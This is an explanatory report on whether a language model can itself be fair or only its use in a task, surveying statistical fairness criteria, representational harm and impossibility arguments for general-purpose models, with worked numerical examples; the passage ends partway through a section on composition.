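# Can a language model itself be fair, or only its use in a task?

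## Background: models, systems, tasks and measures of fairness

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind many tools that translate, summarise and draft text. They learn from very large collections of human writing, including its habits in describing women and men. Researchers have studied the effects on models, which they call "bias", for about a decade. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues found 146 papers on the subject from before May 2020. The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. People don't read embeddings, and an embedding by itself doesn't decide whether someone gets a loan. Researchers disagree about whether an embedding can still be unfair, and about whether a whole model can be unfair apart from what people do with it.

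### From weights to a sentence

A language model, in the technical sense, is narrower than a chatbot. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a computational system that takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next word. This is a conditional distribution, p(next token | text so far), where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In their example with a four-word vocabulary, a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

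A neural network computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. A network trained on text in which "he" often follows "The professor said that" may come to associate professors with men. Jurafsky and Martin use this example to show how a model can pick up associations that lead to unfair treatment. Developers then train the model further on instructions with suitable responses, on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models, and on problems with checkable answers. This further training also changes the weights, so its effects are part of the model.

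Suppose someone opens a chat window and asks for a story that begins "The nurse said that". The software puts a system prompt before the request. This is a standing instruction written by the company running the service, and the user normally does not see it. The software then splits the whole string into tokens and replaces each token with its embedding. The network processes the sequence and returns a distribution. In an invented example with only three possible next words, "she" might get 0.70, "he" 0.20 and "they" 0.10.

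A further rule has to pick each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as producing generic and often repetitive text. Another draws at random according to the probabilities, but then rare and odd words turn up too often. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, written τ. The network first produces a raw score u for each token, and the probability of a token is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. With the same weights, the nurse is "she" in about 70 stories out of 100 at τ = 1, 91 at τ = 0.5, 52 at τ = 2, and all 100 under the rule that always takes the most probable token.

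The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a marker for the end of the response. The software may then pass the result through a filter. Somebody then reads the output, such as "The nurse said that she would be back before dark."

A model, a system and a task all contribute to a generated sentence that calls a nurse "she". The model consists of weights, which determine a probability distribution over possible continuations of any input text. The system includes the model, the system prompt, the temperature, the filter, the chat window and the people who act on the output. The task is a specified use, with given inputs, a purpose and people whom the results affect. Calling a nurse "she" may be fine in a bedtime story for a parent, but it is a mistake in a hospital's handover note about a male nurse called Daniel.

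The weights clearly belong to the model, but the probabilities it produces also depend on the system, because a system prompt is part of the text so far. A company that adds "do not assume anyone's gender" to the prompt may well change the probability of "she" without changing the model. So any measurement of how strongly "the model" prefers "she" is taken after some particular text, and the result might have been different after another text.

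Embeddings seem to avoid this difficulty, since a researcher can inspect them without generating anything. An embedding might have 768 or 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Words with similar meanings lie near each other. For example, "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "juice" than to "soup". Distances can also reflect social associations. *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) describes a well-known test that compares how near two sets of names lie to two sets of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, and treats "no difference" as the ideal result. The same arithmetic can show whether "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he".

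A result like this is an intrinsic measure because it comes from a model's representations or word probabilities, with no task specified. An extrinsic measure comes from a system's results in a specified task, such as the error rates of a tool that sorts job applications. Some tests fit neither description well. For example, researchers sometimes have a model complete stock sentence openings that mention different groups, then rate how favourable each completion is. These tests measure a model's outputs, but the outputs have no use outside the test.

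### Bias, fairness and two kinds of harm

The word "bias" causes much of the confusion in this field. In their survey, Blodgett and colleagues found researchers using "racial bias" for distances between embeddings, for differences in the emotional intensity that software assigned to sentences containing different names, and for software that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The people at risk are sometimes those a text mentions and sometimes those who wrote it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling any of these things bias is a moral judgement, and that most of the papers never explain what is harmful, to whom, or why.

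*Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) uses "bias" for discriminatory and unjust results as well as inaccurate or merely disparate ones. That definition is reasonable for a field concerned with harm, but using it here would assume too much about whether a model can be unfair at all. This report therefore uses "bias" for a measured association or difference linked to a social group, and "fairness" for the moral standard that people or groups should not be wrongly disadvantaged.

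On that usage, the 0.70 for "she" is a bias, but calling it unfair requires a further argument. Two people who accept the figure could still disagree about whether it is unfair, because they have different views of what people owe one another. One might defend it because most nurses are women. The other might reply that a service which repeats the pattern in millions of stories strengthens the expectation that nursing is women's work, even if the pattern is accurate.

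The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes the view that a use of an algorithm should be judged by the ordinary sense of fairness, which is itself contested, rather than by a special kind. The entry also separates two complaints. A woman may object that a system treated her worse than a comparable man, or that it treated her worse than it ought to treat anybody, for example because it was inaccurate or because no one could explain its result. The statistical criteria below compare groups, so they bear mainly on the first complaint.

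One kind of harm is allocative harm, which occurs when a group is wrongly denied resources or opportunities. The encyclopedia describes a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an online advertisement for careers in science and technology, which reached more men than women although its design was gender-neutral. They hypothesized that other advertisers had outbid it for women's attention. Although the study concerns an advertising system rather than a language model, it shows how women can miss information about an opportunity without anyone intending to exclude them.

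A representational harm occurs when a text or image demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, even if no job or loan is at stake. Talat and Blodgett give the example of generated text that routinely misgenders transgender and non-binary people. Blodgett and colleagues urge researchers to treat such harms as serious in their own right, because they found many justifying work on stereotypes by pointing to imagined later effects on the filtering of CVs. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

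The likely harm depends largely on the task. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) lists representational harm as the risk in generating language, and adverse decisions as the risk in filtering CVs. One general-purpose model can do both tasks.

### Three statistical criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, mostly for decisions about people. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three, which can be written with three symbols: A for a person's group, Y for the true outcome, and D for the decision.

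In an example with invented numbers, an employer uses a system to choose among 100 women and 100 men. D = 1 means the employer hires the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well (Y = 1) | 40 | 60 |
| Hires among those | 30 | 45 |
| Would not do it well (Y = 0) | 60 | 40 |
| Hires among those | 15 | 10 |
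| All hires (D = 1) | 45 | 55 |

**Independence**, also called demographic parity, requires the decision to be statistically independent of the group: P(D = 1 | A = woman) = P(D = 1 | A = man). Both groups must have the same chance of a job. Here the rates are 45% and 55%, so the system fails this criterion.

**Separation** requires the same thing among people with the same true outcome: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 1 and for y = 0. The employer hires 75% of the capable women (30 of 40) and 75% of the capable men (45 of 60). Among applicants who would do badly, the employer hires 25% of each group. The system satisfies separation because its error rates are the same for women and men.

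**Sufficiency** instead compares people who received the same decision, and requires the rate of good outcomes among them to be the same in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = woman) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = man), for d = 1 and for d = 0. The system fails this condition too, because 67% of the women hired would do the job well (30 of 45), against 82% of the men (45 of 55). Among rejected applicants, the figures are 18% for women and 33% for men.

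For yes-or-no decisions like this one, Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, match separation with "equalized odds" and sufficiency with "subgroup calibration", both common terms in the technical literature. The employer's critics and defenders can each cite a correct statistic from the same table because an imperfect system generally cannot meet all three criteria when the groups differ in Y.

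Passing a criterion does not make a procedure fair, either. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. This satisfies independence, but the carelessly chosen group will then do worse on average and acquire a bad track record. Separation is weak when Y itself reflects injustice. If "does the job well" means a high rating from a manager who marks women down, equal error rates measured against that rating are weak evidence of fairness.

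Text raises a more basic difficulty with Y than hiring does, because Y may not exist. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done, but the question has an answer. A bedtime story has no true outcome, so separation and sufficiency, which are both defined in terms of Y, can't be stated for it. Jurafsky and Martin make a similar point about evaluating chatbots in general, that there is no such thing as the correct conversation.

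Independence contains only D and A, and some version of it can still be applied. An evaluator could request 1,000 stories, half about a girl and half about a boy, and compare how often the child solves the problem without help. But the evaluator must first choose to count this outcome, and to compare by the character's gender rather than the reader's. If the rates differ, the formula doesn't determine whether the difference wrongs anybody.

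Unlike a bedtime story, many generated texts contain details that can be checked for correctness. The handover note about Daniel can use the right or wrong pronoun, so a hospital could compare pronoun error rates for male and female nurses. Both the note and the story are generated, so whether separation and sufficiency apply depends on the task.

### The question and four answers

Researchers disagree about whether a language model itself can be fair or unfair, or only its use in a task. Barocas and colleagues hold that fairness is a property of actions, outputs and decision processes, never of models. A weaker claim is that a model might be fair for one known use, but no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses. Talat and Blodgett come close to this view when they ask how one would understand fairness in a tool for tutoring students compared with one for writing stories or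 travel itineraries. A third view, which conflicts with both, is that a model can be unjust before anyone uses it. This view draws on Lazar and Stone's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on the advantaged group. The most optimistic position is that engineers can make a model fair regardless of how anyone later uses it, for instance by altering its representations until they carry no information about gender.

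## The case that only actions, outputs and decisions can be fair

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that calling any model fair or unfair is "meaningless", because only an action, an output or a decision process can be either. They make this claim in one paragraph of a long chapter on testing for discrimination, just after listing faults in language software. For example, langid.py, a tool that identifies the language of a text, labelled 13.2% of tweets in African-American English as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in more common forms of the language. They first make a narrower objection, to research on stereotypes in word embeddings. They argue that an embedding represents a unit of language and does not correspond to any task, so it has no "ground truth" (a correct answer to compare it with) and harms nobody. In their view, asking whether an embedding is fair has no meaning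 until someone names a downstream task, which is a later use of the embedding.

### From embeddings to all models

The paragraph is short enough to set out as numbered steps:

1. An embedding represents a piece of language and does not correspond to any task.
2. Without a task, there is no ground truth.
3. Without a task, there is no harm to people.
4. A question about fairness needs either a ground truth or a harm to people.
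5. So a question about the fairness of an embedding has no meaning until someone names a task.
6. More generally, fairness is not an attribute of models.

Barocas and colleagues do not state step 4. The step must include the word "either", because they count stereotyped text as harmful, and a stereotyped bedtime story has no ground truth.

The argument is fairly strong for embeddings. Suppose "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he". A job site that matches adverts to people by distance between embeddings might then show nursing jobs mostly to women. A historian might use the same numbers to study how newspapers of the 1950s wrote about work. The association is the historian's finding, so removing it would spoil the research. It is hard to say what calling the numbers themselves unfair would mean without considering how they are used.

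The move from step 5 to step 6 is weaker, because steps 1 and 2 are false of many models. The model inside langid.py has only one task, and every tweet has a right answer. Even a language model has a kind of ground truth, because the next token in its training text is known. A researcher could compare how well it predicts text written by women and by men without mentioning any user. Only step 3 might apply to such models, as the claim that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. That may well be true, but embeddings are a poor test of it, because an embedding does nothing by itself, while a language model can produce sentences.

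In the same chapter, Barocas and colleagues sort language software into four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Examples | Sources of disparity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Identifying a language, turning speech into text | Too little training text from some groups | Worse service |
| Automating judgement | Detecting toxic comments, grading essays | Human labels, too little training text from some groups | Adverse decisions |
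| Predicting outcomes | Filtering CVs | Various, including human labels | Adverse decisions |
| Sequence prediction | Generating language, translating | Cultural stereotypes, historical prejudices | Representational harm |

The last row is awkward for the argument because a language model, by definition, predicts sequences. If "generating language" is enough of a task to support a question about fairness, then a language model already has a task, and step 1 is false of it. Barocas and colleagues could answer that the row covers a whole family of tasks, and that an evaluator still has to say whether the text is a bedtime story or a hospital's handover note. That answer seems right, but it needs a reason for treating the particular use as decisive, and the paragraph on embeddings doesn't give one.

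Including outputs makes this position harder to defend. Barocas and colleagues allow that an output can be unfair, so a generated sentence can be unfair even if nobody has based a decision on it. A language model determines how probable each sentence is after a given text, so someone who calls the sentence unfair will naturally want to say the same of the model that made it probable.

### Predictions and decisions

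In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue that a system that makes decisions about people can be fair or unfair, but a prediction model cannot, because a prediction has no direct effect on anyone and people can use the same prediction in different ways. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They argue that racial discrimination begins when judges act on the tool's scores, and that the risk model itself does not discriminate.

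Their main example is a bank that wants to know the probability p that an applicant will repay a loan. The bank earns α if the applicant repays and loses β if not. If it refuses the loan and invests the money elsewhere, it earns γ. The expected profit from lending is pα − (1 − p)β, and lending is the better choice when this exceeds γ. Rearranged, the rule is to lend when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Only p comes from the model. The other quantities come from the bank's business, and a change in any of them moves the threshold.

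Some invented numbers show why this matters for fairness. Let a default cost the bank 40 and the other investment earn 2. At a low interest rate, a repaid loan earns 10, and the threshold is 42/50, or 0.84. At a higher rate a repaid loan earns 20, and the threshold falls to 42/60, or 0.70. Now suppose the model produces these estimates:

| Estimated probability of repaying | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
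| 0.90 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 20 |

Using the same model, the bank lends to 40 women and 60 men at the low interest rate, which violates independence, and to 80 of each at the higher rate, which satisfies it. A bank can also keep both the model and the interest rate fixed and set separate thresholds for women and men so that its decisions meet its chosen fairness criterion. Engineers call this post-processing, and Scantamburlo and colleagues cite it as a leading example of how one model can be part of both a fair system and an unfair one.

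On this view, the people who build models still have duties. The decision-maker has the final responsibility for fairness, but can't meet it without information from the modeller. Besides the model and its accuracy, the modeller has to report how each group's scores relate to its actual repayment rates, and how each group is distributed over the range of p. Without those distributions, the bank in the example could not have known that a threshold of 0.84 would separate women from men and one of 0.70 would not.

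The argument fits calibration less neatly. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the people given a 0.90 probability of repaying do repay. Scantamburlo and colleagues quote a remark by Hutchinson and Mitchell that calibration belongs more to a model than to its use, because it does not depend on any threshold. Equal calibration for women and men is the sufficiency criterion applied to scores, so an auditor can check one of the three main statistical criteria before the bank has decided anything. Some of the evidence about fairness is therefore available from the model alone, at least for models that predict a definite outcome. This does not refute the argument, since meeting a criterion is not the same as being fair.

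Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) similarly conclude in *What Is Fairness?* that a model can't be unfair in itself, although it can lead people to act unfairly. They start from Aristotle's view that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Whether people count as equal always depends on the task, and society has to decide which differences between them matter for hiring, say, or for taxation. The paper calls what matters "task-specific merit". A treatment is fair if it follows from the person's merit by a rule that never gives the less deserving more. A model may estimate a person's merit, but it does not treat anyone in any way.

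Bothmann and colleagues use a neutral term to describe the model itself. They call it "statistically discriminative" with respect to gender if it gives different predictions for two people who differ only in gender. Suppose Anna and Peter differ only in gender and each has a true probability of 0.6 of doing a job well, but the model predicts 0.6 for Peter and 0.5 for Anna. An employer who hires everyone above 0.55 hires Peter and rejects Anna. Bothmann and colleagues would call this "descriptively unfair" because the employer has treated equals unequally. An employer who ignores the scores and interviews both has treated them alike, although the model is still statistically discriminative.

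An accurate model can also go with unfair treatment. Suppose Anna's true probability is 0.5, because clients are less cooperative with women, and the model estimates it correctly. Rejecting Anna is then not descriptively unfair, but Bothmann and colleagues call it "normatively unfair" if society has decided that gender must not count, even through its effects on other things. In that case, a fair employer needs an estimate of how Anna would do in an imagined world where gender has no such effects. Because a model's accuracy and fair treatment can each occur without the other, there is good evidence that they are different things.

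Their standard is very demanding, though. If the rule responds to every difference in estimated merit, any error in estimating a person's merit makes that person's treatment unfair. A model also works from a finite list of features, and people with the same features still differ. Bothmann and colleagues therefore accept that almost everyone is treated unfairly, even with the best estimate those features allow. The standard also makes the model's accuracy central to fairness, and a critic might reasonably ask how much it matters that the model itself isn't unfair if nobody can use it to follow such a rule fairly.

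### One score and three uses

A hypothetical example shows both the strength of the argument and its limit. Suppose a model scores job applications from 100 women and 100 men, and rates 30 of the women and 50 of the men "high". An employer could do at least three things with these scores.

| Use of the score | Women | Men | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the high scorers | 30 hired | 50 hired | Men |
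| Interview everyone | 100 interviewed | 100 interviewed | Neither |
| Give extra training to the low scorers | 70 trained | 50 trained | Women |

The measured bias is a gap of 20 percentage points in every row of the table. If that gap made the model unfair to women, it would be odd for the same gap to give them more of the training places. The outcomes in the table also depend on what the employer does with the scores afterwards. Interviewing everyone gives both groups the same access to interviews, but an interviewer who has seen the scores may still judge the high scorers more leniently.

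The example so far doesn't settle whether the scores are right. Suppose 50 women and 50 men would do the job well, and all the high scorers are among them. The model has found every capable man but missed 20 capable women. If the employer hires by score, those 20 women lose jobs they deserved. If the employer interviews everyone, they get another chance. If the employer trains the low scorers, they attend a course they don't need, which may benefit them if it is paid or burden them if it takes up their evenings. What happens to the women still depends on how the employer uses the scores, but the model has made the same mistake about them in each case, and that mistake affects every use that relies on the scores. People who think a model can be unjust before anyone uses it start their argument here.

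Barocas and colleagues describe Buolamwini and Gebru's test of three commercial tools, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a face as female or male. All three made more errors on female faces than on male ones, by 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points. Barocas and colleagues think a new threshold could correct this fairly easily, without changing the training. The tools also made more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones, by 11.8 to 19.2 points, which they call the deeper problem. A new threshold can trade one kind of error for another, but it can't add information that the model failed to learn. Equal accuracy also wouldn't settle what Barocas and colleagues consider the more important question, which is why anyone would build such a tool when by far its most common use appears to be targeted advertising in public places.

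A tool that is fair in one setting can stop being fair when it is moved to another. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this the portability trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They hold that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that software is only one part of these. For example, a risk score might come with a guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some figure if courts use the recommended thresholds. That guarantee may not hold if judges follow the score only some of the time, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others. They warn that labelling code "fair" encourages people elsewhere to adopt it without asking what has changed.

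### What "meaningless" could mean

Barocas and colleagues say it is meaningless to ascribe fairness to models. They could mean several things by this, and the evidence that would count against the claim depends on which they mean.

Taken strictly, the claim is that "unfair model" is a category mistake, like "dishonest thermometer", and no measurement could make the word apply. Selbst and colleagues come close to this when they call it a "category error" to apply fairness to technology apart from its social context. But this view conflicts with ordinary speech, in which people call exams and rules unfair before anyone sits the exam or enforces the rule. A club rule that bars women is unfair from the day the club adopts it, even if no woman ever applies.

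A defender of the strict claim can reply that a rule is a written decision process, and that the claim allows decision processes to be fair. But then a CV-scoring model with a fixed threshold that triggers automatic rejection letters is also a decision process, and it may differ from the model alone by only a few lines of code. The strict claim is more plausible for a model whose use nobody has fixed, such as a general-purpose language model, although its makers usually have some uses in mind.

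On a milder reading, a model may be fair or unfair, but nobody can find out by examining it alone. This reading fits the sentence about embeddings, in which Barocas and colleagues object to asking fairness questions without reference to a task. Evidence could overturn this milder claim. If bias in embeddings reliably predicted unfair results across many tasks, an evaluator could learn about fairness from the model before anyone used it. Researchers have looked for such correlations, and their results are important for judging the milder reading, though they don't affect the stronger claim that calling a model fair or unfair is a category mistake.

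"Fair model" may also be shorthand for "model that gives fair results in these uses", just as "safe medicine" means one that is safe at a certain dose for certain patients. The phrase can be true, but it is incomplete until the speaker names the uses. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is easiest to read this way. According to the paper, a model that appears fair in one use may do harm in another, depending on the people affected, the setting of the decision and the larger system around the model. Barocas and colleagues sometimes write in this shorthand themselves where the use is obvious. In the same chapter, they remark that hate speech detection models treat markers of dialect as signs of toxicity, which results in discrimination against minority speakers.

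The shorthand reading is the easiest to defend. It explains why the verdict on the bank changed with the interest rate, and it lets people keep their ordinary ways of speaking. On this reading, though, "meaningless" is an exaggeration of "incomplete". Unlike the category-mistake reading, it also leaves open whether anyone could list and check enough uses to call a general-purpose model fair, and whether some faults would show up in every use on the list, in which case naming the uses would add little.

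Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position on safety. Their *AI safety is not a model property* compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts a number of their points but argues that the sensible place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or setting. That argument is about where to fix a problem, so it applies to fairness whether or not a model itself can be fair. Even if only the hiring can be unfair, retraining the model may be the easiest way to stop a CV filter from marking women down.

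### Generated text as a speech act

Hiring and lending suit the argument well, because a person or a rule always uses the score to make a decision about the applicant. A chatbot's words go straight to the reader. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot which subjects to take and it replies that women are too emotional for engineering. The reply demeans her, even though nobody has made a decision about her. Scantamburlo and colleagues' first reason, that predictions have no direct effect, does not fit this case. They say that their findings do not directly apply to recommender systems, where people receive a prediction and decide for themselves. A chatbot giving advice is similar. They also set aside a philosophical debate about whether people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them.

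Bothmann and colleagues' definition is no easier to apply. It compares how a person is treated with what that person merits for the task, but the chatbot's remark is about women in general. No applicant is being ranked, and it is unclear whose merit should enter the formula.

Barocas and colleagues have an answer, since they count outputs among the things that can be unfair, but they don't explain how a string of words from a machine can wrong anyone. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin held that people do things by speaking, and he distinguished three aspects of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words in their order. The illocution is what the speaker does in saying them, here making a request. The perlocution is the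 utterance's effect, intended or not, such as the listener passing the salt.

Corvi and colleagues treat a language system's outputs as speech acts of this kind. The chatbot's illocutionary act is to stereotype women. Its perlocutionary effects might include the girl feeling hurt at once and dropping physics a year later. On this account, a representational harm is an effect, separate from the behaviour that causes it. They are most concerned with the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

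They define three kinds of harmful act. A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other groups, and treats the shared trait as a mark of who really belongs. The remark can be flattering, such as "women are born carers", or critical, such as "women are too emotional". A demeaning act also sets a group apart and disempowers it, but doesn't make the trait a test of membership. One of their patterns is "Why are [social group] always whining?", which likens adults to children. An erasing act presents a hierarchy as simpler than it is, for example by denying that non-binary people exist.

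Austin's theory was made for speakers with intentions, and Corvi and colleagues deny that language systems have any. They place the meaning with human readers, who interpret a chatbot's sentence by the same conventions they use for one another's, so it can insult them even though nobody intended an insult. This seems a good description of what happens to the girl. It also supports the view that harm requires a use, because the harm depends on somebody reading the sentence in some situation. The same words would have a different effect in a linguist's collection of sexist remarks.

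Corvi and colleagues also hold that entrenchment takes place when the system generates the output. But if meaning depends on a reader, it is hard to see how a sentence could entrench anything if a filter deletes it before anyone sees it. At least in such cases, they would do better to say that the harm begins when someone reads the output.

A more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that their framework covers single behaviours but not distributions over many outputs. "The nurse said that she would be back before dark" is not a stereotyping act under their definition, and neither is the next story with a female nurse. But a thousand stories in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man could still be unfair, although no single sentence in them is.

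The same difficulty is sharper for erasure, because a group can disappear without anyone denying that it exists. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) reads Corvi and colleagues as analysing outputs, and suggests that in place of an erasing statement a system could have produced either a statement that recognises the group or an empty string (no text at all). Saying nothing is plainly better than denial in a single reply, but non-binary people are left out if a thousand stories never mention them.

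Barocas and colleagues discuss a case much like the thousand stories. Researchers compared the share of women in Google's image results for 45 occupations with women's actual share of those jobs in the United States. They found weak evidence that the results exaggerated the real imbalance, and the differences were minor. Barocas and colleagues then ask whether the system would have been fair if the shares had matched exactly. They think a yes would be too simple. Stereotypes and workforces differ between countries, and accurate pictures of a skewed workforce can still leave women without visible role models, even though no single photograph is at fault. Their question is about the search system as people use it, not about a model.

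Barocas and colleagues could treat the thousand stories the same way and judge the service that produces them, including its system prompt and temperature. That is reasonable, since changing the temperature alone can make "she" much more or less common for nurses. But the weights supply the probabilities in every case, and each company that licenses the model starts with the same weights. If the model's stories never included a female surgeon under any ordinary prompt or setting, Barocas and colleagues could still refuse to call the model unfair, but they would have to direct the complaint at the people who released it, since releasing a model is an action.

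## The claim that no general-purpose model can be fair across its uses

If "fair model" is short for "model that gives fair results in these uses", someone has to name the uses and check them. That takes little work for a tool that only identifies languages, but much more for a model that screens CVs, drafts emails and writes bedtime stories. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can finish that work for a general-purpose model. The 2025 version holds that fairness as the technical criteria define it is "intractable" for general-purpose language models, even on a single nontrivial metric.

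Anthis and colleagues think it makes sense to ask whether a model is fair and that the answer is no, whereas Barocas and colleagues think the question is meaningless. Evidence could therefore in principle prove Anthis and colleagues wrong, for instance a useful model that satisfied independence wherever people used it. Their claim also goes beyond the conflict between the three statistical criteria within a single use, because it is about whether a model could meet just one criterion in all its uses.

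### Keeping gender out of free text

A simple way to make a decision fair is to hide the person's gender from whoever makes it. Engineers call this fairness through unawareness. A lender, for example, can delete the gender column from its records. Goldman Sachs, which ran the Apple Card, said in its defense that it did not know applicants' gender, after some married couples noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands.

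Gender is harder to remove from free text than from a table with a gender column, because it appears in names and pronouns, and in Spanish or German in nouns as well. Cutting such details can also remove meaning. In an example about nationality from Anthis and colleagues, Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If an editor changes "Portugal" to "a country", readers lose the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Even careful editing leaves clues that language models are good at using. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles.

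Experiments on decisions about people support the same conclusion. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of candidates for promotions, university places and loans. Most models chose the woman slightly more often. Deleting the gender field narrowed the gap but did not close it, probably because the names were still there. Deleting the names too may not be enough. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of programs that predicted people's occupations from online biographies. The predictions showed significant gender bias even without names and pronouns.

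The argument is convincing about training text, but a model that learned a great deal about gender in training can still make a particular decision without any sign of the person's gender. An employer who gives the model only test marks and a list of certificates comes close to this. Unawareness was also a weak standard to begin with, because other columns in a table can reveal a person's gender. *Dubious Debiasing* (2024), an earlier workshop version of the paper, repeats the common verdict that unawareness is "naive". Ruling out unawareness excludes one easy way to achieve fairness, but not the others.

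### Fairness to the people who write the content

Researchers who study search engines also ask whether a system is fair to the people whose content it shows. They usually want exposure to be either equal for everyone or proportional to how relevant each person's content is. The same goal applies to some uses of a chatbot. If someone asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, an evaluator can check how often the answers mention each shop.

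Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to roast coffee beans. It may give a full answer based on what people have written on their websites, without sending the reader to any of them. If a woman and a man each run a site about roasting and both lose all their visitors, their exposure is equal, at zero, so the service fully satisfies a fairness rule that requires equal exposure. Anthis and colleagues say that language models can make such criteria obsolete, and suggest treating the company behind the model as another party, one that takes value from the writers.

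This shows that a particular measure can stop working, but a company could still treat the writers fairly by adding links to its answers or paying for the content. Either change would leave the model's weights as they are, so this argument fits the view that fairness belongs to the system rather than the model.

### One model and two applicant pools

The central argument is that a model must meet different requirements for different populations and uses. For the claim about populations, Anthis and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021).

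Suppose a language model screens applications for jobs in care homes. In effect, it recommends an interview for everyone who holds a certain certificate and nobody else, whatever their gender. Three towns use it, each with 100 female and 100 male applicants.

| Applicant pool | Women with the certificate | Men with the certificate | Women invited | Men invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 60 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
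| Town B | 30 | 60 | 30% | 60% |
| Town C | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

The same model satisfies independence in Town A and fails it in Town B, where perhaps the local college admitted few women to the course. The result depends on the share of women and the share of men who hold the certificate, not on the number of women relative to men. If Town A had 200 female applicants and 120 of them held the certificate, the rates would still be equal.

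Town C is unrealistic, but the proof relies on it. If a rule doesn't give everyone the same answer, some people in one group must get a yes and some people in the other must get a no. In a population made up half of the first set of people and half of the second, the rule gives a yes to everyone in one group and a no to everyone in the other, which is the largest possible violation of independence. Only a rule that invites everybody or nobody satisfies independence in every population. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for separation, and it applies to nearly every rule that makes mistakes.

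Under the theorem, every useful rule fails in some population, but another rule may still work there. For example, the employer in Town B could satisfy independence by also inviting 30 women who lack the certificate but have years of experience. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population in advance can achieve independence.

The theorem is also about a fixed rule that turns facts about a person into a yes or a no, whereas a language model receives instructions as well. In Town B, the prompt could explain that few local women were able to take the course and ask the model to count experience too. The same weights would then apply a different rule in each town. So the theorem applies to a model with a fixed prompt, but it doesn't show whether one model could be fair in every town if each employer wrote a suitable prompt. Anthis and colleagues seem to allow for this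 when they suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to enforce fairness in a way that suits the context.

Different uses can place conflicting demands on a model even when they involve the same person. A lender may want gender to play no part in deciding whether a woman gets a loan. The same woman may want the model's help with an email about how the men in her office treat her, and her doctor needs to know whether she is pregnant. A developer who weakens the model's associations with gender to suit the lender may make it worse at the other two tasks. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* gives a similar example, in which a model altered to avoid racist language may become useless for finding old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house. To avoid such side effects, a developer would have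 to change how the model handles gender in one task without affecting any other, which Anthis and colleagues call infeasible with current methods.

They make the same point about two other definitions of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, and who counts as similar depends on the task, as Bothmann and colleagues also hold. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same result if their gender had been different. Changing the name on a CV from Anna to Peter doesn't test this properly, because a man might also have had different hobbies, a different first job and no career break. To know what else would have changed, an evaluator needs a separate causal account for each setting of how gender affects people's lives.

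### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Companies often connect several models, or connect a model to other software, and the combined system can be unfair even if each part is guaranteed to be fair. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this for decisions about people. Their running example is online advertising, where competing bids could produce a result like the one for the science-careers advertisement.

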